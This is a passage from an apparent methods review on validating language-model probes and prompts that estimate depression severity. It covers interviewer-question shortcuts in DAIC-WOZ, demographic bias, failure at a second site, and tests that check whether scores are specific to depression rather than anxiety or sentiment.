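| *The MADRS Pipeline* | Clinical trial interviews | MADRS | GPT-4.1, prompted | 251 interviews | 4.04 |
| Weber and colleagues | Real and synthetic German interviews | MADRS items | Fine-tuned BERT | 126 interviews, cross-validated | 0.83 per item |

Only rows from the same study support a direct comparison of methods. Lee and colleagues' result is nearly comparable with those of Merzougui and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues trained on 140 people instead of 107 and tested on one fewer. The other rows differ in the depression scale, the kind of text and the people tested. An error of 4 points is a much larger share of the 27-point PHQ-9 than of the 60-point MADRS.

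This problem remains if each error is divided by the length of the scale, as Tieleman and colleagues did in June to compare their model with others. If most people in a sample have similar scores, guessing the same score for everyone still gives a small error. A better measure is how much a method reduces the error from such a guess in the same sample. The Qwen embedding reduced it by 25% in the voice diaries. If the error from guessing on DAIC-WOZ is taken as 4.74 points, Mistral's shallow head reduced it by roughly 19% and Llama's reasoning prompt by roughly 39%.

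## Finding shortcuts and testing on new groups of people

A probe can predict held-out scores well by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with depression in one dataset without being a sign of it. Testing on held-out people from the same dataset does not reveal the problem, because they had the same kind of interview or came from the same clinic as the people in the training set. Researchers therefore have to look for shortcuts directly and test the probe on people and texts from other sources.

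### The interviewer's questions

The best-documented shortcut is in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of classifier on either the participant's words alone or the lines of Ellie, the animated interviewer. One was a fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links each interview to the words in it and ignores their order.

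On the 35 development interviews, the GCN reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 with Ellie's lines and 0.85 with the participants' words. The Longformer reached 0.84 and 0.72. The F1 scores for the two groups imply that the GCN made four mistakes with Ellie's lines and five with the participants' words, a difference of only one person. That small difference matters less than how well the GCN did without the participants' words.

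Ellie's lines are informative because her follow-up questions depend on earlier answers. She may ask anyone whether they have a diagnosis of depression, but "do you still go to therapy now" usually follows a yes. In one interview, the GCN relied on four of Ellie's questions and ignored the one about diagnosis. Most of the revealing questions come late. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's lines did as well as one trained on all of them (0.84), while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

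A history of depression makes current depression more likely, so the follow-ups have some predictive value. But the PHQ-8 covers only the last two weeks, and the participant in that interview was diagnosed at about age ten and left therapy as a teenager. A probe that relied on the therapy question could give a recovered patient a high score, and it would fail in a clinic that asks every patient about therapy.

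Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, an Italian collection of interviews with 64 depressed patients and 52 controls. The table gives the macro-F1 for the Longformer. The ANDROIDS figures are cross-validation averages, and there was no separate test set.

| Dataset | Participant, development | Interviewer, development | Participant, test | Interviewer, test |
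|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | – | – |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The interviewer's advantage was largest on ANDROIDS, even though the interviewers there were told to say little. The GCN relied on questions about family, work and the past week, so interviewers may have asked patients and controls different things. Some of the "interviewer" signal could also come from silence, if depressed people pause more. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the researchers treated everything between a participant's utterances as interviewer speech and transcribed it automatically. One E-DAIC transcript contains the interviewer line "Thanks for watching!", which the speech recogniser probably invented during a pause.

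On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the Longformer did better with the participants' words than with the interviewer's lines, reversing its earlier result. It scored 0.53 with the interviewer's lines, not far above the 0.41 from labelling all 47 people "not depressed". The GCN still did slightly better with the interviewer's lines, but its score with them fell from 0.88 to 0.62, and its score with the participants' words fell from 0.85 to 0.59. The 0.88 is evidence that models can exploit the interviewer's questions, but this shortcut works less well on new interviews than that score suggests.

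Some of the fall probably comes from choosing the best configuration on only 35 interviews. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* tried 96 configurations on E-DAIC, and the one with the best cross-validation result ranked twentieth on the official test set. The official training and test interviews also differ from each other, according to the audit.

### Keeping the questions out of hidden states

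Researchers who use hidden states have to delete the interviewer's lines before they give the text to the model. Discarding the interviewer's tokens afterward is not enough. If a participant answers "yes" to a question about therapy, the hidden state for "yes" also reflects the question, and an average over the participant's tokens would still contain that information.

Deleting the questions still leaves some information about them, because an answer such as "I stopped going when I was a teenager" reveals what the question was about. It also makes short answers hard to interpret. The questions can stay when everyone answers the same ones, as in Onysk and Huys's studies. For a flexible interview, researchers could keep the questions that every participant heard and leave out the follow-ups and their answers.

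Prompting a model without training it on depression scores avoids part of the problem, because the model cannot learn which questions go with high scores in that dataset. The audit makes this argument for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that was given both sides of the E-DAIC interviews and reached an AUC of 0.825. A network trained on embeddings of the participants' words alone reached 0.647. But a prompted model can still infer from a question about therapy that someone has had treatment. Running it on the participants' words alone would show how much of its advantage comes from the interviewer's questions.

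### Symptom talk, text length and posts about other people

The topic of a passage can also strongly affect the prediction. The audit compared passages with much and little talk of symptoms from the same 275 E-DAIC participants. A text classifier's predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy passages, although each person had only one PHQ-8 total. This is partly reasonable, since people with more symptoms have more to say about them. But if an interviewer asks one person more about symptoms than another, that person's predicted probability could rise. A language model selected the passages, so the exact size of the effect depends on which passages it selected.

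Longer interviews may get higher scores for a similar reason, if people who report problems get more follow-up questions. In the DAIC-WOZ training data, participants' speech averages about 1,600 tokens, with a standard deviation of almost 900. Hidden states can reveal this length even without the interviewer's lines, because the last token's hidden state may reflect its position, and a mean over few tokens is noisier than a mean over many. Researchers can check for this by predicting the scores from word count alone, then refitting the probe with every text cut to the same length.

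On social media, a post about depression or self-harm may not be about its writer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros examined the mistakes their self-harm probes made on one of two datasets. The false positives were mostly mental health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Many of the posts the probes missed used figurative language, discussed legal cases or news, or referred to pop culture. A depression probe with the same weakness would give high scores to a campaigner or to a worried parent writing about a child.

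The probes' AUC was 0.70 to 0.82 on that dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the other, depending on the language model. The researchers trained new probes for each dataset, so poor transfer doesn't explain the gap. They attribute it to figurative posts in the harder dataset and cleaner labels in the easier one. A high AUC may therefore depend more on how the posts were collected than on the hidden states. Probes can even predict a text's label from its source, as they might in the study by Zhu and colleagues, whose mood excerpts all came from books.

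### Age, gender, race and language

A probe can use a person's age or gender as a shortcut if the text reveals it and depression scores differ between the groups. *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models* (2026) used embeddings to cluster transcripts of 1,338 French speakers describing their last 24 hours, without using any scores. Cluster membership accounted for about 27% of the variation in age. People in the youngest cluster talked about internships, and those in the oldest talked about housework, family meals and television.

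However, demographics did not explain most of the link with depression. When the same people described their feelings and sleep, the clusters accounted for 23% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals, compared with 5% for age, sex and education together. After adjustment for those three factors, the clusters accounted for 22% of the remaining variation. But people in the most depressed cluster were 25 years old on average, so some of its content may reflect the concerns of young adults in general.

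Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, studied short recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch from people with a history of major depression. In the Spanish data, 62% of the women's recordings but only 47% of the men's had a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more. The English data showed no such difference, but speakers with high totals were on average six years younger than the rest. A probe could therefore use gender as a shortcut in Spanish and age in English. To address this, the researchers compared models on samples of 208 recordings with balanced groups. Age still affected performance more consistently than gender, and accuracy differed noticeably between languages.

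A probe can also miss a larger share of depressed people in one group than in another. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa on DAIC-WOZ. The model's sensitivity was 0.53 for women and 0.39 for men. It was 0.71 for white participants, 0.46 for African Americans and zero for Hispanic participants, but only three of the Hispanic participants were depressed, which is too few to estimate sensitivity.

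The study's labels may also contain errors. It counts 42 of 186 participants as depressed, but 56 of all 189 score 10 or more. The difference of 14 equals the number of depressed people in the official test set, so the researchers may have counted those people as not depressed.

Junias and colleagues then changed the training to reduce the differences between groups. One method penalised differences in the training loss and brought sensitivity to between 0.98 and 1.00 in all three racial and ethnic groups. This result is nearly perfect on the paper's fairness measure, which compares only sensitivities. But the balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only about 0.57. That implies a specificity of about 0.15, so the model flagged roughly 85% of people without depression. Studies should report both sensitivity and specificity for each group.

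More data from an underrepresented group may not solve the problem. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) compared Black and white Facebook users in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, their model was more than three times less predictive for the Black users. It still performed poorly when they trained it on Black users' posts. Rai suggests that the researchers may have needed more data, or that stigma kept people from showing signs of depression on social media.

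De Freitas (2024) argues in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that people may hide mental illness in public posts but talk about it in more private settings. If so, a probe that fails on these people's public posts might still work on their therapy messages, but this would need testing.

There is less evidence about dialect. Junias and colleagues describe a Hispanic participant whom their model wrongly classified as depressed, possibly because of informal or vague phrases such as "I don't even know". This is only one case, but researchers could test the explanation by rewriting the same answers in different dialects and comparing the predictions.

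### Testing an unchanged probe at a second site

The audit tested something close to a linear probe on new groups of people. It reproduced a published classifier for CMDC, a set of 78 Chinese interviews with depressed patients and healthy controls. The classifier embeds each question and answer with ERNIE, a Chinese relative of BERT, applies logistic regression, and averages the resulting probabilities for each person. On held-out people from CMDC, it had an F1 of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.98.

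The audit then applied it, without refitting, to two other Chinese datasets. MODMA contains interviews with patients and controls, and PDCH contains consultations with HAM-D ratings. HAM-D has no single agreed cut-off, so the audit tried three.

| Dataset | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, HAM-D of 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, HAM-D of 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
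| PDCH, HAM-D of 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |

The macro-F1 scores suggest that the classifier gave everyone in a dataset the same label. If a share p of the people really have that label, the macro-F1 is

p / (1 + p)

The three PDCH scores match those of a classifier that labelled all 62 people "not depressed", if 9, 35 and 50 of them were below the three cut-offs. The MODMA score is also consistent with giving all 36 people the same label.

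With some local scores, researchers can easily correct a wrong cut-off by choosing a new one or, for a probe that predicts totals, by fitting a regression of actual on predicted scores. But neither correction improves the AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks people. On PDCH, the ranking was about as good as guessing or worse. On MODMA, it may be somewhat informative, but with 36 people the 95% interval for the AUC is roughly 0.5 to 0.85.

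The AUC of 0.98 within one dataset did not predict this failure. One likely reason for the failure is that nearly everyone in PDCH seems to have at least mild symptoms, whereas in CMDC the classifier had to separate depressed people from healthy controls. Its input also included the interview questions, so it may have relied on how the CMDC interviews were conducted. ERNIE is older and much smaller than the models in recent probing studies, and a newer model might transfer better.

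*Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a systematic review, also found that models combining text and speech became clearly less accurate on external data. The French study above analysed Italian, Chinese and Spanish speakers as well, and found that clusters were related to depression diagnoses in the Italian and Chinese groups. This shows that embeddings can contain relevant information in several languages, but the study formed new clusters for each group, so it didn't test whether a probe fitted in one language would work in another.

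A second site can also help rule out contamination, which occurs when a language model has already seen the test transcripts in training. According to the audit, this is unlikely for DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC because researchers have to apply for access, but it can't be ruled out. Some papers have published interview excerpts together with the participant's depression status. Public Reddit posts are much more likely to have been in the training data. The safest test uses interviews recorded after the language model's training data ends.

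### Other kinds of text

Accuracy can drop even for the same people when they talk about a different topic. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) recorded two interviews with each of 110 people at a university. One asked about their life history, including work, relationships, sleep and health. The other asked about symptoms of depression, and the answers determined their depression score. The study then prompted language models to predict that score from each transcript.

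With GPT-4 Turbo, R² was 0.80 for the symptom interview and 0.27 for the life history. The symptom interview had an unfair advantage because the score it was used to predict came from the same answers the model read. The researchers say that such a test measures agreement between two raters of the same material. The advantage disappeared when they compared predictions with the participants' PHQ-9 totals instead, with correlations of 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history.

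These models were prompted, so the lower accuracy on life histories did not come from training on a different kind of text. A trained probe would face that difficulty as well. The same concern applies to the MADRS results of Kebe and colleagues, whose models read the same interviews the raters had used to assign their scores.

Results also depend on which question people are asked. In the French study, clusters of answers about feelings and sleep were clearly related to PHQ-9 totals and explained roughly 19% of the variation in them (η² = 0.19). For questions about past or future events, η² was 0.05 or less.

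When people read a fixed passage aloud, the words carry no information about the speaker. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols* that only the voice can be evidence in these recordings. If a text probe separates depressed from healthy readers of the same passage, it must be using reading errors, transcription errors or some other difference in the transcripts.

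### When the language model changes

A probe's weights only make sense for the language model and layer they were fitted on. Suppose a person's hidden state in one model is (3, 1), and the probe has weights (2, 0) and a constant of 4, so it predicts a score of 10. Another model might hold the same information in the opposite order, as (1, 3). The same probe would then predict 6, and it would need weights of (0, 2) with the same constant to predict 10 again.

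Real models differ much more than this. The four models that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied have hidden states of 1,024 to 3,072 numbers, so a probe's weights for one would not fit another. Their scales also differ, with self-harm and control posts 3.1 apart along the self-harm direction for one combination of model and dataset and 6,767 apart for another. Moving a probe to another layer of the same model fails for a similar reason. Directions from the first and last thirds of each network had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 to 0.38, where 1 means the same direction.

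When the language model changes, researchers need to run the original texts through the new model, choose the layer and penalty again, refit the probe and repeat the tests. A team that stored only the old hidden states cannot do this, because it also needs the texts and scores. Even a minor update, further training or a different chat format can change the hidden states, so a clinic should record the exact version it uses and keep a few reference texts whose hidden states it can compare after any change.

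### An order for the checks

Researchers can start with checks that need no new data. Refitting the probe to random control labels will not reveal a shortcut, because random labels are unrelated to the shortcut.

1. Fit the same kind of probe to the interviewer's lines alone, and fit simple regressions to word count, age and gender. If any of these comes close to the full probe's accuracy, the full probe may be using the same information.
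2. Mask words about diagnosis, therapy and medication in both the training and test texts, then refit the probe. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking the same number of random words, since any masking removes some information.
3. Compare people with high and low depression scores who match on age, gender, education and the source of the text. Report the errors for each demographic group with confidence intervals, and do not draw conclusions from groups with only a handful of depressed people.
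4. Read the texts with the largest errors in both directions and note the likely cause of each. Use cross-validated predictions for the training participants, so that the final test set stays unused.
5. Test the unchanged probe, including its cut-off, at a second site with different interviewers. Then set aside some of that site's participants to recalibrate the predictions, and report the results for the rest before and after recalibration.

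## Testing whether the score is specific to depression

A probe can work at a second site and still measure something broader than depression, such as general unhappiness. To rule this out, researchers have to compare its scores with measures of anxiety, negative feeling and physical illness.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with depression questionnaires, because no perfect measure of depression exists to check them against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that when no criterion is fully adequate, researchers have to ask which underlying attributes, or constructs, explain people's scores. Evidence on this question is called evidence of construct validity.

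"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Anxiety is then the better explanation, because an ambition test should be related to career goals.

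In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different traits. To test both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. The numbers below are invented, with reliabilities in brackets.

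| | Depression questionnaire | Anxiety questionnaire | Depression probe | Anxiety probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Anxiety questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Depression probe | **0.60** | 0.45 | (0.75) | |
| Anxiety probe | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.80 | (0.75) |

The bold numbers measure convergent validity, and both are reasonably high. They are also higher than the two values of 0.45, which compare different traits measured by different methods. Exceeding those values is the minimum that Campbell and Fiske require for discriminant validity.

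Under a stricter requirement, the depression probe should correlate more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with the anxiety probe. The probes fail, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.80 respectively. The 0.80 is higher than the probes' own reliability, so the two probes measure nearly the same thing. With three or more traits, researchers can also check whether the traits are related in the same way under every method.

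Campbell and Fiske found that most measures fail the stricter requirement, because scores depend on the method as well as the trait. In one early study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Two probes applied to the same text also share a method, so both scores may rise if someone writes dramatically.

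The methods should be as different as possible, because Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, not validity. Answers to questions derived from the PHQ-9, as in Onysk and Huys, therefore test validity less strongly than text on other topics.

### How much depression and anxiety scores overlap

In their study of 704 people, Onysk and Huys gave a language model the participants' answers about depression and had it fill in three questionnaires. Its totals correlated at 0.87 with the participants' own PHQ-9 totals, 0.84 with their SDS totals and 0.75 with their totals on the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. The GAD-7 figure compares inferred anxiety with reported anxiety, so it doesn't measure how strongly a depression score correlates with the GAD-7.

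The answers may contain separate information about anxiety, or all three of the model's scores may measure general distress. To interpret the 0.75, we need to know how strongly the questionnaires correlate with each other. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 in 963 people recruited online, about half of them because they reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety.

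Suppose the model had simply reused its depression estimate as its anxiety estimate, and that this estimate was related to anxiety only through the PHQ-9 total. Its correlation with the GAD-7 would then be about

0.87 × 0.82 = 0.71

The actual figure of 0.75 is only slightly higher, and the 0.82 comes from a different sample, so the result is weak evidence that the model can tell anxiety from depression. But it doesn't show poor specificity either, because even a perfect measure of depression would correlate strongly with the GAD-7. Correlating inferred depression with reported anxiety, and inferred anxiety with reported depression, would be more informative.

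Depression and anxiety scores overlap partly because many people have both conditions and partly because the questionnaires ask similar questions. The PHQ-9 asks about being "fidgety or restless", and the GAD-7 asks about being so restless that it is hard to sit still. *ALIGNS* (2025) compared embeddings of 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items. The average correlation between an anxiety item and a depression item was 0.679, compared with 0.751 between anxiety items and 0.775 between depression items. The anxiety item "I felt indecisive" correlated at 0.870 with the depression item "I had trouble making decisions".

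A probe is unlikely to be more specific than the scores used to train it. In Gu and colleagues' data, the GAD-7 would fail Campbell and Fiske's test because it correlated more strongly with the PHQ-9 (0.82) than with the Penn State Worry Questionnaire (0.76), which is also supposed to measure anxiety. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers have quantified it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

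Li and colleagues interviewed 110 people twice and found that their models' depression scores correlated moderately to strongly with anxiety, post-traumatic stress and general distress, and negatively with life satisfaction and emotional stability. They count the negative correlations as evidence of discriminant validity, but a measure of general unhappiness would produce them too, so these correlations do not show that the scores are specific to depression.

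### Predicting depression and worry from the same answers

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of specificity on hidden states. Participants answered two questions, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" and the same question about being worried. They answered each question in four ways, by choosing words from a list and by writing words, phrases and a longer text. The researchers averaged the hidden states from the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa-large and fitted ridge regressions to the questionnaire totals.

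| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7, reported by participants | 0.82 |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7, both predicted from all eight answers | 0.93 |
| PHQ-9 predicted from the depression text, GAD-7 predicted from the worry text | 0.56 |

With all eight answers, the predicted totals correlated with the actual totals at 0.78 for the PHQ-9 and 0.77 for the GAD-7, but the two predictions were more alike than the two actual totals. This happens when hidden states predict what two scores share better than how they differ. Gu and colleagues also trained a regression to predict the standardised PHQ-9 total minus the standardised GAD-7 total. Its predictions correlated with the actual difference at 0.38. The hidden states therefore accounted for about 60% of the variation in each total but only 14% of the variation in the difference.

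Even so, 0.38 is better than it looks, because subtracting two closely related scores removes much of what they measure and leaves the errors. The reliability of the difference is

[(R₁ + R₂)/2 − r] / (1 − r)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the questionnaires and r is their correlation. With the two-week retest reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.86, this gives 0.19, so the highest possible correlation would be about 0.44. With reliabilities based on how consistently people answer the items (0.95 and 0.93), the limit is about 0.82. The hidden states clearly contain some information that separates depression from anxiety, but how much they miss depends on which reliability is right.

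Using separate texts lowered the correlation between the predictions to 0.56, and Gu and colleagues recommend asking about each condition separately. But each prediction then rests on a single text and is less reliable, with retest correlations of 0.66 for depression and 0.53 for anxiety. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation between the predictions from 0.56 to about 0.95, and the correlation between the questionnaires from 0.82 to about 0.96. Separate texts may therefore add noise more than they improve specificity, although retest correlations also reflect real change and the corrected figures are rough. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026), which assesses this study, also considers its discriminant validity an open question.

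### Comparing the pattern of symptoms

Onysk and Huys also examined whether the language model reproduces the correlations between symptoms. For the participants, they correlated each of the eight PHQ-8 items with each item of another questionnaire, such as the GAD-7. For the model, they took one written answer at a time, had the model infer every questionnaire item from it, and correlated the inferred scores with the actual ones. This gave two correlation tables of the same shape, M_P for the participants and M_L for the model.

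To compare the tables, they used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into separate patterns:

M_P = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U assigns weights to the eight symptoms, and the matching column of V assigns weights to the questionnaire items. The matching number in S is the strength of that pattern. One pattern might link all symptoms with all items, as general severity would, while a weaker one might contrast sleep with mood. The researchers then measured how strongly the same patterns appear in the model's table:

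S_L = Uᵀ M_L V

similarity = 1 − |S_L − S|² / (|S_L|² + |S|²)

where |·|² is the sum of the squared entries.

This similarity can be high even when the model misses every distinction between symptoms. Suppose that, among participants, two sleep items correlate at 0.7, two mood items correlate at 0.7, and sleep and mood items correlate at 0.5. The general pattern then has a strength of 1.2 and the contrast between sleep and mood a strength of 0.2. If all the correlations in the model's table are 0.6, the general pattern still has a strength of 1.2, but the contrast has disappeared. The similarity is nevertheless

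1 − 0.04 / (1.44 + 1.48) = 0.99

Onysk and Huys also used measures that are more likely to reveal such a loss because they weight the stronger and weaker patterns equally. In their earlier study of 422 people, they reported that the model's tables matched some of the blocks of related items in the participants' tables.

They applied the same measures to their supervised SAE, giving it the hidden state for one answer at a time. Because the SAE predicts only the nine PHQ-9 items, this comparison can show whether the SAE preserves relations among depressive symptoms, but not whether it separates them from anxiety. The SAE may also lose some differences between symptoms, because the researchers trained it on averages over all eight answers. They acknowledge they have not yet tested whether the part of the hidden state it uses is specific to depression.

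### Removing anxiety and sentiment

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related after removing what a third score can explain. For a probe's prediction p, a PHQ-9 total x and an anxiety score a, it is

(r_px − r_pa r_xa) / √[(1 − r_pa²)(1 − r_xa²)]

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether severity scores were specific to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), using prompted models instead of probes. The models' scores correlated at 0.63 with a PTSD questionnaire and 0.38 with negative affect, a measure of general negative feeling. The correlation with the PTSD questionnaire was still 0.55 after controlling for negative affect.

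The test is harder for depression because the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 correlate at 0.82, whereas the formula implies that the PTSD questionnaire and negative affect correlated at only about 0.5 in that study. Suppose a probe correlates at 0.70 with both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. Its partial correlation with the PHQ-9, controlling for the GAD-7, is 0.31, but this doesn't show that the probe is specific to depression. A probe that measured only general distress could get the same result, because the GAD-7 measures distress imperfectly and controlling for it doesn't remove all the variation due to distress.

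Researchers should therefore calculate the partial correlation in both directions. For this probe, the correlation with the GAD-7 after removing the PHQ-9 is also 0.31, so its score is no more specific to depression than to anxiety. If the probe's correlation with the GAD-7 were 0.57 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.49 with the PHQ-9 and about zero with the GAD-7. Researchers can also estimate latent correlations between the constructs, which account for the measurement error in each score. Marsh and co-authors use these in their extension of Campbell and Fiske's framework.

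The other obvious explanation is that the score measures sentiment, or how positive or negative a text sounds. This is a serious possibility for the depression direction that Zhu and colleagues built by contrasting depressive with positive texts. They describe the direction as an "emotional valence gate".

To find out whether a probe adds anything, researchers can score the same texts with an ordinary sentiment classifier, predict PHQ-9 totals from sentiment alone, and then add the probe's prediction. With both predictors, the share of variation explained is

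R² = (r_px² + r_sx² − 2 r_px r_sx r_ps) / (1 − r_ps²)

where s is the sentiment score. If the probe correlates with the PHQ-9 at 0.60, sentiment at 0.50, and the two with each other at 0.70, R² rises from 0.25 with sentiment alone to 0.37 with both. The comparison has to use held-out people, since adding a predictor always improves the fit on the training data.

A small improvement would be hard to interpret, because low mood is a symptom of depression and removing sentiment also removes part of what the probe is supposed to measure. A more informative test would compare depressed people with people who are angry, grieving or physically ill but not depressed, and whose texts sound equally negative. No published study appears to have done this with a probe on hidden states, or to have reported the probe's partial correlation with depression after controlling for both anxiety and sentiment.

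### Predicting single symptoms

A probe that distinguishes symptoms should predict a person's sleep problems better from signs of poor sleep than from general severity. But a probe can predict each item fairly well from general severity alone. The PHQ-9 items in Gu and colleagues' data were so consistent that they must have correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and with the total at about 0.85. A probe that estimated only the total, and correlated with it at 0.75, would therefore correlate with a typical item at about 0.63.

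The supervised SAE's item correlations were about 0.6 and higher, so they could mostly reflect general severity. Onysk and Huys could test this by checking whether each predicted item agrees best with its own actual score, or whether it still predicts that score after controlling for the total of the other eight items.

Some symptoms are hard to separate even when a model is prompted to find each one. *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to find sentences showing evidence of each symptom in the Beck Depression Inventory. With guidelines induced for each symptom, the model reached an F1 of 0.508 for loss of pleasure but zero for loss of energy. The inventory lists tiredness or fatigue as a separate item from loss of energy, but people use words such as "tired" and "drained" to describe both symptoms.

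### Following change within a person

To tell whether treatment is working, a clinic needs a score that changes when the patient's symptoms change. *Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms* notes that the PHQ-9 can do this. A probe may predict differences between people well but still miss changes in one person over time.

Suppose one patient's PHQ-9 total falls from 18 to 10 during treatment, and another's rises from 4 to 6. A probe predicts 15 for the first patient both times and 5 for the second both times. Across the four measurements, the correlation between predicted and actual totals is 0.84, even though the probe detects neither change. To test whether a probe tracks change within a person, researchers should correlate the change in each person's prediction with the change in their questionnaire total.

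Gu and colleagues retested 122 people after two weeks. The PHQ-9 totals predicted from the longer depression text had a retest correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire. The predictions were therefore less stable, which could reflect noise or a response to real changes. It is unclear which, because the study did not correlate changes in the predictions with changes in the PHQ-9.

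In the strongest evidence so far, Emden and colleagues' personal models for the German voice diaries could hardly detect small increases in severity. *EmoTrack* (2026) models how symptoms change over five counselling sessions, but its clients are synthetic, and the researchers generated their symptom scores from existing datasets. A model that learns to follow these scores may not be able to follow a real patient's symptoms.

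*Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (2026) analyzed real therapy transcripts from about 12,000 patients, of whom 33% had a clinically significant improvement in depression and 38% in anxiety. It grouped patients by how their emotional language developed and found one group that tended to improve and one that tended not to respond. This suggests that language over the course of therapy contains information about outcomes, but the study did not use a severity probe.

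Onysk and Huys also applied their SAE to the diary entries that participants wrote in the mood experiment. About half of the participants wrote as the fictional diarist, and the others wrote about their own lives. If the SAE gave a higher score to a low-mood entry that a participant wrote as the diarist, it would be responding to the mood of the text, not to a change in the participant's depression.

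### Whether a total score is worth predicting

Zhu and colleagues object to a single depression score because people with the same total can have different symptoms. A probe trained on totals learns to give these people the same score, even if they need different help. If their symptoms have different causes, the probe's scores may show no relationship to brain activity or treatment response because they combine several conditions.

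Even so, the symptoms tend to rise and fall together. In Gu and colleagues' data, one factor common to all nine PHQ-9 items accounted for about 84% of the variation in the total score. The figure may be lower among patients alone, because mixing healthy and diagnosed people in a sample makes the common factor look stronger. The factor could also be general distress rather than depression.

A lack of specificity may not matter much for screening. In a new sample of 145 people, the PHQ-9 totals that Gu and colleagues predicted from the depression text correlated at 0.32 with the number of healthcare visits for mental health in the past year, compared with 0.35 for the actual PHQ-9 totals. GAD-7 totals predicted from the same text also correlated at 0.32, so the score did not have to be specific to depression to be related to use of care. A clinic can use a general severity score to decide whom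 to interview first, and the interview can then establish whether the person has depression, anxiety, both or neither.

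## Testing whether the model represents and uses the construct

A probe can predict depression scores well even if the language model has no concept of depression severity. Suppose three of the numbers in a hidden state record how much a text mentions poor sleep, crying and hopelessness, and the probe has learned the rule

predicted score = 2 + 4 × sleep + 5 × crying + 6 × hopelessness

If a text's hidden states contain values of 1 for sleep, 1 for hopelessness and 0 for crying, a probe can combine them into a predicted severity score of 12. But the model itself might use each value only to choose the next word and never combine them into anything like severity. To test this, researchers can check how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the words alone, then change the hidden states to see whether the model's output changes.

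### Controls for the probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the scores. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly reassigns the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. With about 106 test participants, as in Onysk and Huys's test of their supervised autoencoder, the correlation between predicted and actual scores should then average about zero and rarely exceed 0.2. Higher correlations point to an error in the procedure, such as choosing the layer using the test participants' data. If a person's texts might be in both the training and the test data, researchers should give that person the same shuffled score in both, because a probe that recognises people will then predict even the shuffled scores.

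In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can learn an arbitrary rule about words. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

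| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

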